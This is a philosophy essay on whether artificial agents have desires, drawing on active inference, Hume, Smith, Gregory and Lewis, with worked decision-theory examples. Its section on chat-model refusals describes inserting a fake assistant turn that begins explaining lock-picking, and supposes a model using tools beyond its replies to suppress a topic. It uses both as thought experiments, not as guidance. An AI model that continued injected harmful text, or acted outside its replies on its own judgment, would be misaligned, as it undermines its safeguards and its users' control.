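Torobo's design draws on predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. On this view, the brain raises an arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm and keeping that prediction, although it is false, while reflexes move the arm until the sensations arrive. Theories that treat action as a way of fulfilling predictions are called active inference, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston has done the most to develop them.

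Choosing between plans takes more machinery. Since 2015, Friston and others have built models that score each available course of action by its expected free energy. The agent first estimates its present circumstances from what it observes, then works out how probable each outcome would be if it took a given course. It compares these predictions with another set of probabilities, its *preferred outcomes*. The modeller generally has to supply these in advance, according to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), because most such agents can't learn what they should do. The agent then favours the course with the lowest score:

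expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. If Q(o) is the predicted probability of an outcome o and P\*(o) is its preferred probability, then risk is the sum of Q(o) × ln(Q(o) / P\*(o)) over all outcomes. Ambiguity measures how unreliable the agent's observations would be in the circumstances it expects to reach, so the agent tends to avoid places where it would learn little.

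The courier can be rebuilt this way. The softmax transformation, a standard way to turn utilities into probabilities, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each utility and divides each result by their total. This turns the utilities 10, 7 and 0 into the preferred probabilities in the top row.

| | Fast delivery | Slow delivery | Stuck in the lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.9525 | 0.0474 | 0.000043 |
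| Predicted if it takes the lift | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Predicted if it takes the stairs | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The risk of taking the lift is 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.9525) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.000043), or about 1.55. The risk of taking the stairs is ln(1 / 0.0474), or about 3.05. If the robot can always tell how a trip has gone, ambiguity is zero and the robot takes the lift, as the original courier did. If the stairwell were so dark that a camera reading there was no better than a coin toss, ambiguity would add ln 2, about 0.69, to the score for the stairs.

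But the two couriers don't always agree. At a credence of 0.7 in the lift, the expected utilities tie, but the active inference robot still chooses the lift, which has a risk of 2.44 against 3.05 for the stairs. It keeps choosing the lift until its credence falls to about 0.63. This is because the formula favours matching a whole spread of probabilities, which gives a slight advantage to an option whose outcome is uncertain. Writing utilities as probabilities can therefore change the robot's choices, although it still steers towards fast deliveries.

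### Whether predictions can replace desires

Some supporters of predictive processing have concluded that the mind contains no desires, only predictions. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), call this view a "desert landscape", a phrase the theory's supporters also use. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects to press it because it expects not to be hungry later.

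The standard objection is the dark room problem. A creature that only wanted to avoid prediction errors could find a dark, silent room, predict darkness and silence, and stay there until it starved. The usual reply is that evolution has given animals stubborn, optimistic predictions, such as that their stomachs will be full, which the dark room soon contradicts. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), argues that solutions of this kind either conflict with the evidence or require impossible amounts of computation. In a 2020 paper that Junker and colleagues discuss, he added a problem about learning. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can make someone drink only if she doesn't give it up merely because she is thirsty and hasn't drunk. But she should give it up when she learns that the water is contaminated. If we explain her behaviour with desires, we can say that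 she now wants something else to drink, and the rest of her beliefs can stay the same. Without desires, the prediction needs an exception for contaminated water and for every other circumstance in which she shouldn't drink it.

Yon and colleagues argue that a single state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be holding the mug. Active inference deals with this by giving less weight to sensory evidence about the hand until the movement is complete. But people monitor their movements as they make them and correct a reach if something knocks it off course. Addiction is also hard to explain with predictions alone, because some people feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect to be unrewarding.

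Supporters have offered answers to this. Andy Clark, in *Beyond desire?* (2020), treats desires as webs of prior "beliefs", and Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (2024), develop the idea that the brain gives some predictions priority over others. Priority could explain why hunger overrides curiosity, but it doesn't obviously explain how someone keeps track of where her hand is while a false prediction about that hand has priority.

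These objections apply to theories with only one kind of state, and models that use expected free energy have two. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue everywhere, but its preference for red stays the same. Similarly, the rebuilt courier predicts a one in five chance of getting stuck if it takes the lift, while its preferred probability is about one in 23,000. As a forecast for the same trip, the second figure would be wildly inaccurate. Predictions and preferences are easy to confuse because, as *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out, researchers write both with the letter P even though the two usually differ.

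Junker and colleagues report that Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer argued in 2022 that some terms in the expected free energy formula function as desires and have a world-to-mind direction of fit. Friston himself co-wrote a paper that takes the same position. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) write in *Active Inference* that the framework "explicitly preserves" the classical structure of belief and desire, with preferences expressed as log-probabilities.

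Keeping preferences in a separate part of the model is not quite enough to make them independent of beliefs. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations from 2021 in which an agent learns its preferences by counting what it encounters, using the same kind of rule by which it learns about its surroundings. If it meets obstacles more often than its goal, it comes to prefer obstacles. They compare the agent to a diner who happens to have ordered spaghetti more often than anything else, concludes that he likes spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of his life. His tastes can no longer differ from his expectations, and the agent's "preferences" are tied to its beliefs in the same way. Active inference therefore eliminates desire in some models and reformulates it in others, depending on how each model revises its probabilities.

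### Goals that shape the description

The section has so far asked whether an agent keeps its picture of the world separate from its goals. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) doubt that the picture comes before the goals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a set of states to describe the task, then adds a reward function to evaluate them. Amir and colleagues propose instead that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a world model both arise from a goal. They take the idea from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that people group things under a concept because those things serve the same purpose. For a thirsty person, various objects count as cups because she could drink from any of them.

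Formally, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that the goal ranks equally belong to the same "telic state". For example, if someone can walk to the park by six routes and only cares about getting there, all six form a single telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café form one state and the rest form another. Learning then means changing one's behaviour so that the resulting experiences come closer to a desirable telic state.

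This undermines the simple picture on which an agent first describes the world neutrally and then decides what it likes. Because of what its table rewards, the courier needs to distinguish a working lift from a faulty one but doesn't need to know the colour of the doors. However, the goal determines only which distinctions matter. Wanting coffee makes it relevant whether a route passes the café, but doesn't affect whether it does. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. That model has to fit the world whatever the agent's goal, so beliefs and desires can share a vocabulary and still have different directions of fit.

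### Refusals as desires or as expectations

A chat model is a language model trained first to predict text and then to reply as an assistant. Many chat models refuse to discuss certain subjects. One could say that such a model *wants* the assistant to avoid these subjects, or that it very strongly *expects* the assistant to avoid them, and the two descriptions can seem equivalent.

They may well do so for a single refusal. The model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words and selecting from them, so a strong enough expectation that the assistant will refuse produces a refusal. As with Torobo's arms, the prediction directly determines the output. Nothing has yet contradicted the expectation, so nobody can tell whether it would change if something did.

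The descriptions imply different behaviour when there is a mismatch. Suppose someone inserts a passage into the conversation, formatted as the assistant's own words, that begins to explain how to pick a lock. Suppose also that the model's credence was 0.99 that this assistant is a cautious kind that gives such explanations one time in a thousand, while other assistants give them half the time. By Bayes's rule, the passage should reduce that credence to 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.005), or about 0.17. If the refusals came from an expectation that responds to evidence, the model should now tend to continue the explanation. If they came from a desire that the assistant avoid the subject, the model should break off, and perhaps retract what it appeared to have said. An expectation that is very resistant to evidence could have the same effect, so this test alone isn't decisive.

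It would also help to see what the model does when it can do more than refuse. An expectation about the assistant's words can be self-fulfilling only through those words. Someone who wants a subject to stay out of a conversation will also change the topic or ask other people not to raise it. A model with the corresponding desire should use whatever means it has, including tools unrelated to its replies. It should also be able to predict accurately that a persistent user will eventually get the explanation out of it, and still refuse now, much as the agent that prefers red can expect to see blue.

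Further training might only have linked a certain kind of request to a certain kind of reply, in which case a refusal would be neither a desire nor an expectation. Millikan thinks a hen's call works this way, bringing her chicks running without their consulting any goal. A model that refused a request in its usual wording but answered it when phrased as a poem would fit this description better than it would fit a desire or an expectation.

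## The Humean theory of motivation

According to the Humean theory of motivation, an agent needs both beliefs and desires to act, because no belief motivates action by itself. If the theory holds for artificial agents, any machine that acts for a reason has desires.

### Hume on reason and passion

The theory is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume set out to prove that reason alone never motivates an action and can never oppose a passion in directing the will.

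Hume thought that reason either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts, but only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Causal reasoning also depends on what people already care about. Someone who dreads a pain comes to dread its causes, which he identifies by reasoning. The reasoning affects what he does, but the impulse comes from the dread. If he were indifferent to both the cause and the effect, learning how they were connected would not move him to act.

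Hume argues that because reason alone cannot produce action, it cannot oppose a passion either. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and if reason could supply one, it could also produce action by itself. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In his view, people believe they feel reason struggling with passion because some passions, such as kindness to children, are so calm that they are easily mistaken for reason.

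Hume also argued that passions don't represent anything, so that a man's anger no more refers to an object than his height does. What represents nothing can't conflict with the truth, and Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. In his view, a passion is unreasonable only if it comes with a false judgement, as when someone longs for a fruit that he wrongly expects to taste good. Few modern Humeans accept this argument, because they think that desires do have contents. Proctor (2010), in *How moral knowledge motivates*, concludes that they can't base their theory on Hume's arguments, because they reject his premises. That is a fair objection to the argument about representation, but Hume's point about indifferent causes and effects doesn't depend on that argument.

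### What moves an agent and what justifies an act

Michael Smith gave the theory its best-known modern statement. As Proctor quotes it, a motivating reason to do one thing consists of a desire to do another and a belief that doing the first would be a way of doing the second. For example, someone's motivating reason to take the stairs might be a desire to exercise and a belief that taking the stairs would be a way of exercising.

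Smith adds that the desire and the belief must be "appropriately related". Proctor shows why this matters with an incident from Sigmund Freud's life. Freud broke his inkstand with an apparently clumsy movement. He wanted his sister to carry out an intention of hers and believed that breaking the inkstand would make her do it. The belief and desire fit the event, but Freud wasn't aware of having decided anything, and Proctor thinks the movement was unintentional. The Humean theory claims that a matching belief and desire are necessary for intentional action, but this case shows that they are not enough.

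Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, argues for a stronger version. On this version, action requires only a desire and a belief about means, and reasoning can change a person's desires only if one of its premises is a desire. Smith's version lacks the condition on reasoning, so it allows someone to reason from beliefs alone to a new desire and then act on it.

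The Humean theory of *reasons* is a separate view about what justifies an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes Galahad, who sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and believes they are evil. His hatred explains what he does without justifying it. *What's Special about Humeanism* describes the Humean theory of reasons as the view that even justifying reasons are grounded in the agent's desires, values and concerns. A person can accept one theory and reject the other. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still accepts Hume's view of motivation but thinks all reflective agents are subject to moral requirements. Whether a machine has desires depends on what produces its behaviour, so only the theory of motivation is relevant to that question.

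### Smith's argument

Smith published his main argument in a 1987 article and repeated it in *The Moral Problem*:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire.
4. So to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to desire.

The action a desire leads to depends on the person's beliefs. Nora's desire for tea leads her to go to the kettle only because she thinks the kettle will help.

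The claim that every motivating reason involves a goal looks doubtful if a goal is a state of affairs that the agent is trying to produce. A woman who keeps a promise because she thinks it her duty may not be trying to produce anything. Proctor therefore rejects the premise on that reading, but he accepts that anyone who acts intentionally has a purpose in some broader sense. The woman's purpose is to keep her promise. Smith needs only this broader sense, because a desire can be directed at actions of a certain kind, as Davidson's pro attitudes were.

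Proctor's further objection concerns belief. A tennis player can return a serve without any beliefs about how to move her arm. If every action required a belief about how to perform it, and acting on that belief required another belief, nobody could start. Sinhababu's version avoids this regress by leaving open whether a desire to move one's hand right now can cause the movement without a belief. Proctor's objection therefore limits the role of belief in action, but gives no reason to think that an agent can act without desire.

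The more serious difficulty is that "must fit" has to mean the same thing in both premises that contain it. If it is normative, meaning that the world *ought* to fit the state, it is hard to see how the argument could reach a conclusion about what actually moves people. If it is dispositional, premise 2 is plausible, because having a goal does seem to involve being disposed to bring something about. But premise 3 then requires that only desires have this disposition, and someone who thinks that certain beliefs motivate will say that those beliefs have it too. The dispositional reading is Smith's better option, but he then needs a separate argument that no belief can have this disposition.

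### Motivated desires

Philippa Foot describes a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. It is natural to say that he wants to avoid being hungry. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that this does not support the Humean theory. He called a desire "motivated" if the person arrives at it by deliberating rather than simply having it. He granted that anyone who pursues a goal intentionally can be said to want it. But this follows trivially from the fact that the thought of tomorrow's hunger moves the man to shop, so the desire need not have helped to move him. John McDowell took over the argument and called such a desire "consequential", meaning that we attribute it to the man only because his belief already makes sense of what he did.

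Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, traces the influence of this passage on Foot, McDowell and Jonathan Dancy, and argues that it proves much less than they think. Nagel argues that because the desire follows from the description of the action, it adds nothing to the explanation. But a statement can follow from another and still name a cause. "He is sunburnt" entails that the sun burned his skin, and the sun did cause the burn. If desire is a causal notion, as Pigden thinks, the shopper's case may be similar, in that we couldn't describe him as acting on his belief about tomorrow unless a desire also helped cause the action.

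This defends the Humean theory without establishing it. To establish it, a Humean can point to people who share a belief but behave differently. In Pigden's example, believing that there is ice cream in the fridge gives him a reason to act, but the same belief gives no reason to someone who doesn't want ice cream. Nagel could reply that tomorrow's hunger is different, because a person who doesn't care about it at all is being irrational. A Humean can agree, and add that this person lacks a desire that a rational person has, the desire for his own future comfort.

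### The virtuous person and besires

McDowell applied the idea to morality in 1978. He argued that anyone who sees a situation as a virtuous person does, with virtue requiring some action, must also see a reason to act. In his view, the virtuous person's understanding of the facts is enough to motivate her, and we ascribe a desire to her afterwards. Her state of mind would be a besire, since it would both represent how things are and move her to act. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022) defends this view and explores McDowell's suggestion that a moral requirement "silences" competing considerations, so that they no longer count as reasons.

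Humeans reply that what looks like one state is two, because either can occur without the other. Leffler (2023), in *Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states*, describes the general view that it is always possible to have a belief without the desire that usually accompanies it, and that either may cause the other. For example, after months of exhaustion, a doctor might be as sure as ever that her patient needs her but no longer feel any inclination to go. Her belief seems to have outlasted her motivation. McDowell has to say that she no longer sees the patient's need as she once did. He may be right, but if the only evidence of the change is that she doesn't go, his view survives the example only because nothing could count against it.

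Hope is a less contentious candidate for a besire. *A State of Besire* (2021) describes a novelist who has sold twenty copies of a self-published book and hopes to win the Nobel Prize. The hope is groundless, as a belief might be, though merely wanting the prize would not be. The hope will also tend to vanish when the winner is announced. But hope can survive evidence that would end a belief. When Brown's boss tells him he won't get a pay rise, he stops believing that he will, but he may still hope that she'll change her mind.

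Smith would try to split hope into a belief and a desire. *A State of Besire* describes a case where this seems to fail. Vera and Alex each have a lottery ticket. Both think winning is possible but unlikely, and both want to win. Alex hopes to win and keeps thinking about what he would buy, while Vera won't let herself hope. A Humean could answer that their desires differ. Sinhababu counts effects on attention among the features of desire, and Vera may also have a strong aversion to disappointment. Hope gives McDowell limited support anyway. Alex doesn't believe he will win, so even if his hope is a besire, it is not an example of a belief that motivates.

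Leffler doubts that people have besires, which are states that both represent and motivate. He borrows a case from Archer in which someone wants to smoke while believing that she has no reason to. If her desire itself represented smoking as something she had reason to do, she would be disagreeing with herself, which seems a strange way to describe an ordinary craving. Leffler then argues that if a fire brigade had mental states beyond those of the firefighters, the best account of it would need besires. He concludes that corporate agents have no such minds, but one could just as well conclude that human psychology is a poor guide to other agents. Sinhababu's view allows for this, since he defends the Humean theory only as a truth about human beings and doesn't think it is a necessary one. His arguments therefore don't show that an artificial agent would need desires in order to act.

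### Whether the theory is trivial

People often do things they would say they don't want to do, such as going to the dentist. The obvious Humean response is to use "desire" more broadly. Smith did this when Mark Platts objected that hopes and wishes also have a world-to-mind direction of fit, and was willing to count all such states as "pro-attitudes". But if the definition is so broad that a desire is any state that produces action when combined with a belief about means, the theory is true by stipulation. Proctor uses the name "Platts's dilemma" for the problem that the theory is false in the ordinary sense of "desire" and empty in the technical sense.

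Sinhababu replies by describing desire in enough detail to make the theory falsifiable. Besides motivating action, a desire makes its object pleasant to imagine and draws attention to anything associated with it. Vivid images of the object strengthen the desire. Desire has two forms: positive desire, which brings delight or disappointment, and aversion, which brings relief or anxiety. The dentist's patient feels relief when the drilling is over, which is evidence that he is averse to toothache. If people regularly acted from duty without any of these signs, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

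Hume's story about Themistocles illustrates the role of mental images in motivation. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greeks and make Athens supreme at sea. The Athenians, told only that the plan was advantageous but unjust, rejected it unanimously. Hume didn't think this proved any great love of justice, since "advantage" is too abstract to picture. Sinhababu adds that they might well have voted differently if someone had described the burning ships and the raids to follow.

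This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, but it makes the theory harder to apply to machines. The courier robot takes no pleasure in the prospect of a fast delivery, and the 10 in its table doesn't grow when the camera shows it a parcel. If pleasure and attention are part of what a desire is, the robot has no desires, and either it isn't motivated or the theory isn't true of it. On the broad definition it has desires, but saying so means little more than that its program ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking.

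### Desires in the background

A woman who stops to help a stranded driver is probably thinking about the driver and his car, not about her own desire to help. Some philosophers conclude that her reason has nothing to do with her desires. Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, discusses Dancy's version of this view, which holds that a motivating reason is never a desire or the fact that one has a desire.

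Philip Pettit and Smith answered objections of this kind in a 1990 article, *Backgrounding Desire*. As Smith now summarises it, the agent attends to a supposed fact when deliberating, here that the driver needs help and that she can give it. Her desire to help and her belief about how to do so stay in the background and cause her to act. Smith accepts that the fact can also be called a motivating reason, but he thinks it motivates her only because of its relation to that desire and belief. He also points out that some agents can't deliberate, and their actions need explaining too.

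The courier shows how this is possible. It has a credence about the lift, but none about its own utilities. Its procedure uses the utility of 10 for a fast delivery to compare the options, without the courier ever reasoning "I value a fast delivery at 10, so I should take the lift". A complete list of the courier's credences about the building would therefore leave out its utilities, which help to determine every trip it makes.

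So the absence of desires from someone's deliberation is poor evidence that desires play no part in it. It doesn't follow that they do play a part, and Pettit was unconvinced by Smith's main argument. His earlier reply to Smith, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), argues that Smith missed the central issue between the two sides and did not settle it in the Humeans' favour.

### The Humean form of expected-utility theory

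Hume's remark about indifferent causes and effects has an exact counterpart in decision theory. Suppose that an agent assigns the same utility, u, to every outcome. For any act A,

EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × u + Cr(S₂) × u + … + Cr(Sₙ) × u = u × (Cr(S₁) + Cr(S₂) + … + Cr(Sₙ)) = u,

because the credences add up to 1. Every act has the same expected utility, whatever the credences are. If the courier assigned 7 to a fast delivery, a slow delivery and getting stuck, the lift and the stairs would both score 7, and no discovery about the lift could favour either of them.

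With the original values of 10, 7 and 0, the lift's advantage over the stairs is 10c − 7, where c is the robot's credence that the lift works. New evidence changes c, which affects the choice only because the robot assigns the outcomes different values. Humeans describe people in much the same way. In Sinhababu's account, motivation grows with the strength of the desire and with the subjective probability that the action will satisfy it.

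An indifferent courier robot might still move. If its program broke ties by choosing the first option listed, and that option was to ride the lift, it would ride the lift all day. The tie-breaking rule would cause those trips, but the robot would assign them no higher utility than the alternatives. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that a system is pursuing anything.

Expected-utility theory thus gives information and values separate roles, as the Humean theory does. But whatever fills the values role need not be a desire. The same arithmetic describes a spreadsheet that an insurance company uses to compare policies. Smith's argument can't show that it is a desire either, because the argument assumes an agent that has a motivating reason. Anyone who doubts that the courier wants things will also doubt that it has reasons or goals in the sense the argument requires.

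Something other than a desire might fill the role. Suppose engineers replace the fixed 10 with an estimate of how good a fast delivery is, which the robot revises as customers rate their deliveries. The formula works as before, and equal estimates would still leave the robot indifferent. But the number now responds to evidence, much as a credence does. An opponent of the Humean theory could call it a belief about value that motivates. A Humean could answer that the robot also needs something that makes it pursue whatever it estimates to be good. The formula is compatible with both descriptions.

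### A robot that runs on a lookup table

A much simpler program could reproduce the courier robot's choices. As before, the robot takes the stairs when it hears a grinding noise. When it hears no noise, Bayes's rule raises its credence that the lift is working to (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.93, and it takes the lift. An engineer could replace the program with two lines, "noise: stairs" and "no noise: lift", and the robot would make the same trips in the same building with the same microphone.

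Neither line represents the condition of the lift or the value of a delivery. If slow deliveries become less valuable, an engineer can lower one number in the original courier, and it will work out which of its choices should change. With the lookup table, she has to work this out herself and rewrite the lines. This gets harder with more evidence, since ten yes-or-no signals about the lift would require 1,024 lines, one for each combination. If the signals are independent given the lift's condition, the original design needs only 24 numbers: two probabilities for each signal, a starting credence and three utilities.

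On Smith's dispositional account, the lookup robot does not have a desire. Smith describes a desire as a set of dispositions to do one thing in one set of conditions, another in different conditions, and so on. A lookup table also pairs conditions with actions, but the robot's conditions are only sounds, and Smith requires them to include the agent's other desires and its beliefs about means. Proctor objects to Smith that a thirsty person might get water in endlessly many ways, including pulling levers on a contraption she has never seen before, so no finite set of dispositions could add up to her desire. A Humean can answer that a single disposition, to do whatever she believes will get her water, produces a different action for each new belief. Unlike the lookup robot, the original courier has a modest version of this flexibility.

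On the Humean theory, then, the lookup robot's trips are not motivated. They have causes, but their purpose belongs to the engineer, who wanted the parcels delivered and wrote the table accordingly. Someone who believes in besires could try to treat each line of the table as a very simple besire, like the hen's call. The line would then have to represent something, perhaps because of its history, as on Millikan's account, since linking a sound to a movement is not enough by itself to make it a representation.

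People have routines like this too. A practised typist hits the right keys without consulting any beliefs about where they are. But she types because she wants to finish a letter, so she will stop when it is done or pick up a pen if the keyboard breaks. The desire her routine serves can also make her abandon the routine. By contrast, if the stairs are closed for repairs and the lift is grinding, the lookup robot will keep driving at the barrier until someone adds a line to the table.

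## Whether a belief about what is good could motivate an agent

If the Humean theory is true, a machine could learn everything about what is good and still have no motive to act on it. Some philosophers reject this because they think desires are beliefs, either about what is good or about what there is reason to do. Others think that an agent who holds such a belief will also have the corresponding desire, at least if the agent is rational. On either view, evidence could change what a machine wants as well as what it thinks about the lift, and a well-informed machine might come to want what is good.

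### Gregory's theory

Gregory (2022), in *Desire as Belief*, summarises the main modern version, which he defends at length in a 2021 book. On this view, to desire something is to believe that you have a normative reason to bring it about. A normative reason is a consideration, moral or not, that counts in favour of an act. If someone who has lost her scarf believes that she has a reason to buy a new one, that belief *is* her desire to buy one. According to a review of *Desire as Belief* in *Mind*, Gregory compares desire with disbelief. To disbelieve that it is raining is just to believe that it isn't, and to desire something is likewise to have a belief with a particular content.

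Gregory agrees with the Humeans that only desires motivate. But people also seem to act on their beliefs about what they have reason to do. If those beliefs are desires, both claims are true. He also argues that his theory explains why desires bear on whether an act is rational. If Vernon wants a milkshake, that helps make it rational for him to get one. A belief that he has a reason to get one would both explain what he does and help make it rational, whereas a mere disposition to get milkshakes would only explain it.

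In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory adds that desires respond to evidence. If a friend offers you a spare plane ticket to China, you work out whether you want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, disputes how far desires respond to evidence. Gregory accepts that a desire, on his view, has both directions of fit, but for different propositions. Like the hen's call, the belief about the scarf has both, since it represents it as true that the believer has a reason to buy one and moves her to make it true that she buys one.

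People often fail to do what they think they have good reason to do. In Gregory's example, Sally knows that she has very good reasons to give up smoking, but she carries on. He replies that Sally does want to stop, which is why her situation is so frustrating, but she lacks motivation. He thinks desire can motivate people without always doing so, just as beer can make people drunk but doesn't always. This is a fair description of many smokers, but it also weakens the theory's consequences for machines, because even if learning that it has a reason to do something gave a machine a desire, the desire might never affect what the machine did.

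The review in *Mind* gives a harder case, a variation on Davidson's can of paint. On a hot day, a thirsty worker sees a vat of creamy red paint that reminds him of a strawberry smoothie. He feels a strong urge to drink it, although he knows it would taste awful and is convinced that he has no reason to. If this urge is a desire, it isn't a belief about reasons, unless the worker is contradicting himself in an extreme way. Most people would say he wants to drink the paint, though Gregory can reply that he is only thirsty, or that the paint merely *appears* worth drinking. The case is good evidence that some desires are not beliefs, but it doesn't show that beliefs about reasons never motivate, which is the claim that matters for a machine that learns about value.

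Gregory's theory covers only beliefs about one's own reasons, so it allows for an amoralist, who judges that she morally ought to do something but doesn't think she has any reason to do it. A machine could therefore know that theft is wrong without having any desire, in Gregory's sense, to avoid stealing. The courier robot's utilities would not count as desires either. According to the review, a belief about reasons must both produce motivation and respond to beliefs about goodness, among other things. The 10 in the courier's table affects which way the robot goes, but it doesn't change in response to anything the robot learns. It is more like what Gregory calls a drive, which is one of the things he suggests simple animals have instead of desires.

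### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

David Lewis argued, in *Desire as Belief* (1988), and a sequel (1996), that a simple theory of this kind conflicts with the standard account of how rational agents revise their beliefs. Let A be any proposition, and let A° (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that it would be good if A were true. V(A) is the desirability of A to the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theory is that a rational agent desires A exactly as much as she believes that A would be good:

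V(A) = Cr(A°).

Lewis added an assumption known as Invariance, that learning A does not change how desirable A is. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, sets out the argument in a few steps:

1. Before the agent learns A, its desirability is Cr(A°).
2. If she learns A, her credence in A° becomes Cr(A° | A), which means her credence in A° given A. The theory still applies, so A's desirability is now Cr(A° | A).
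3. By Invariance, the two desirabilities are equal.
4. So Cr(A° | A) = Cr(A°).

The last line means that A and A° are independent, so learning A would not change the agent's credence that A is good. But this independence must hold for every credence function a rational agent could have, and ordinary learning can make the two propositions dependent.

Suppose Nora wonders whether her sister will move to Lisbon (A) and whether it would be good if she did (A°). Nora gives each a credence of 0.5 and treats them as independent. Then a friend who is always right tells her that at least one of the two is true. Nora rules out the case in which both are false, and by Bayes's rule the probability of each of the other three cases rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

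| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She moves, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She moves, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She stays, and moving would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She stays, and moving would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Credence that moving would be good** | **1/2** | **2/3** |
| **The same credence, given that she moves** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

According to the theory, Nora's desire for her sister to move should now have a strength of 2/3. If she then hears that her sister is moving, her credence that this is good falls to 1/2, and her desire should fall with it. But Invariance requires her desire to stay the same. Nora can't satisfy both the theory and Invariance unless she refuses to revise her credences in the normal way, and Lewis thought it far more reasonable to give up the theory.

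Requiring only a rough match between desire and belief doesn't help. If the friend had instead said that the two propositions were not *both* true, Nora's credence that moving would be good would be 1/3, but it would be zero given that her sister moves. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that such gaps can be large and can go in either direction.

Lewis argues against something narrower than anti-Humeanism in general. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, point out that the equation describes only how a rational agent's desires should match her beliefs. A Humean can accept that requirement and still hold that desires and beliefs are separate states. Gregory sets Lewis's argument aside, and his own theory doesn't imply the equation. On his view, the strength of a desire depends on how weighty the person thinks the reason is, whereas in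 Lewis's equation it depends on how confident she is that the thing is good. Nora might be certain that she has a reason to visit Lisbon but think it a very weak one.

### Ways around the result

Stefánsson and Bradley reject Invariance because it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using. In that theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, desirability measures how welcome the news of a proposition would be. For any proposition B,

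V(B) × Cr(B) + V(not-B) × Cr(not-B) = V(T),

where T is a tautology, such as "B or not-B". A tautology is never news, so Jeffrey fixes its desirability at zero. Suppose an applicant considers getting a job 10 units better than not getting it. If she thinks her chances are even, getting the job has a desirability of 5 and missing out has one of −5. At a credence of 0.9 the figures are 1 and −9, and once she is certain of the job its desirability is 0. Learning that something is true therefore does change its desirability, much as the "death of desire" principle implies.

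This answers Lewis if desirability means news value, but not all utilities are news values. The courier's table, for example, assigns 10 to a fast delivery both before and after the robot makes one. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that someone who believes in objective goodness can keep a fixed ranking of possible worlds and let only the numbers shift. That seems right, but V then no longer measures goodness on a fixed scale, whereas the table's 10, 7 and 0 do.

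Another response is to separate facts from values. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, treat a possible world as a pair in which one part settles all the facts and the other settles what is good. If the agent's credences about facts and about values are independent, learning a pure fact never changes her opinions about value, and both Lewis's equation and Invariance hold for factual propositions. Nora's problem arose because her friend told her something that mixed the two. But people often learn such things. If Nora's sister usually chooses well, the fact that her sister is moving is evidence that moving is good. Bradley and List would then give up Invariance, since Nora's evaluation can be expected to change when she gets evidence about value.

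Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, instead changes Lewis's equation, proposing that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its *expected goodness*, which is the average of the degrees of goodness it might have, weighted by her credence in each. A case from Stefánsson and Bradley shows why degrees matter. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard, and you are 95 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good, and equally sure about Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one. On Lewis's equation, your credence that saving both would be good would have to be 1.9, but no credence exceeds 1. By the same reasoning, if six friends were in the water, your credence that saving a particular one would be good could be at most 1/6. Broome's proposal avoids this problem because saving two people can be twice as good as saving one.

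Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept his proposal, so it doesn't settle whether beliefs about goodness can motivate an agent. Stefánsson and Bradley find that the proposal is consistent with decision theory only if the contents of propositions about value can change.

Hájek and Pettit develop the idea that what "good" refers to might depend on the beliefs and desires of the person using it, just as what "I" refers to depends on who says it. If so, when Nora's credences shift, "it would be good if my sister moved" expresses a new proposition. Her credence of 2/3 is in the old one, so it needn't match her desire. Lewis thought this was too easy, since for almost any set of desires one can find *some* propositions whose credences happen to match. Hájek and Pettit answer that several serious ethical theories make value words depend on the speaker in this way. For example,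 on some of them, the right act is the one with the greatest expected goodness in the agent's own judgment.

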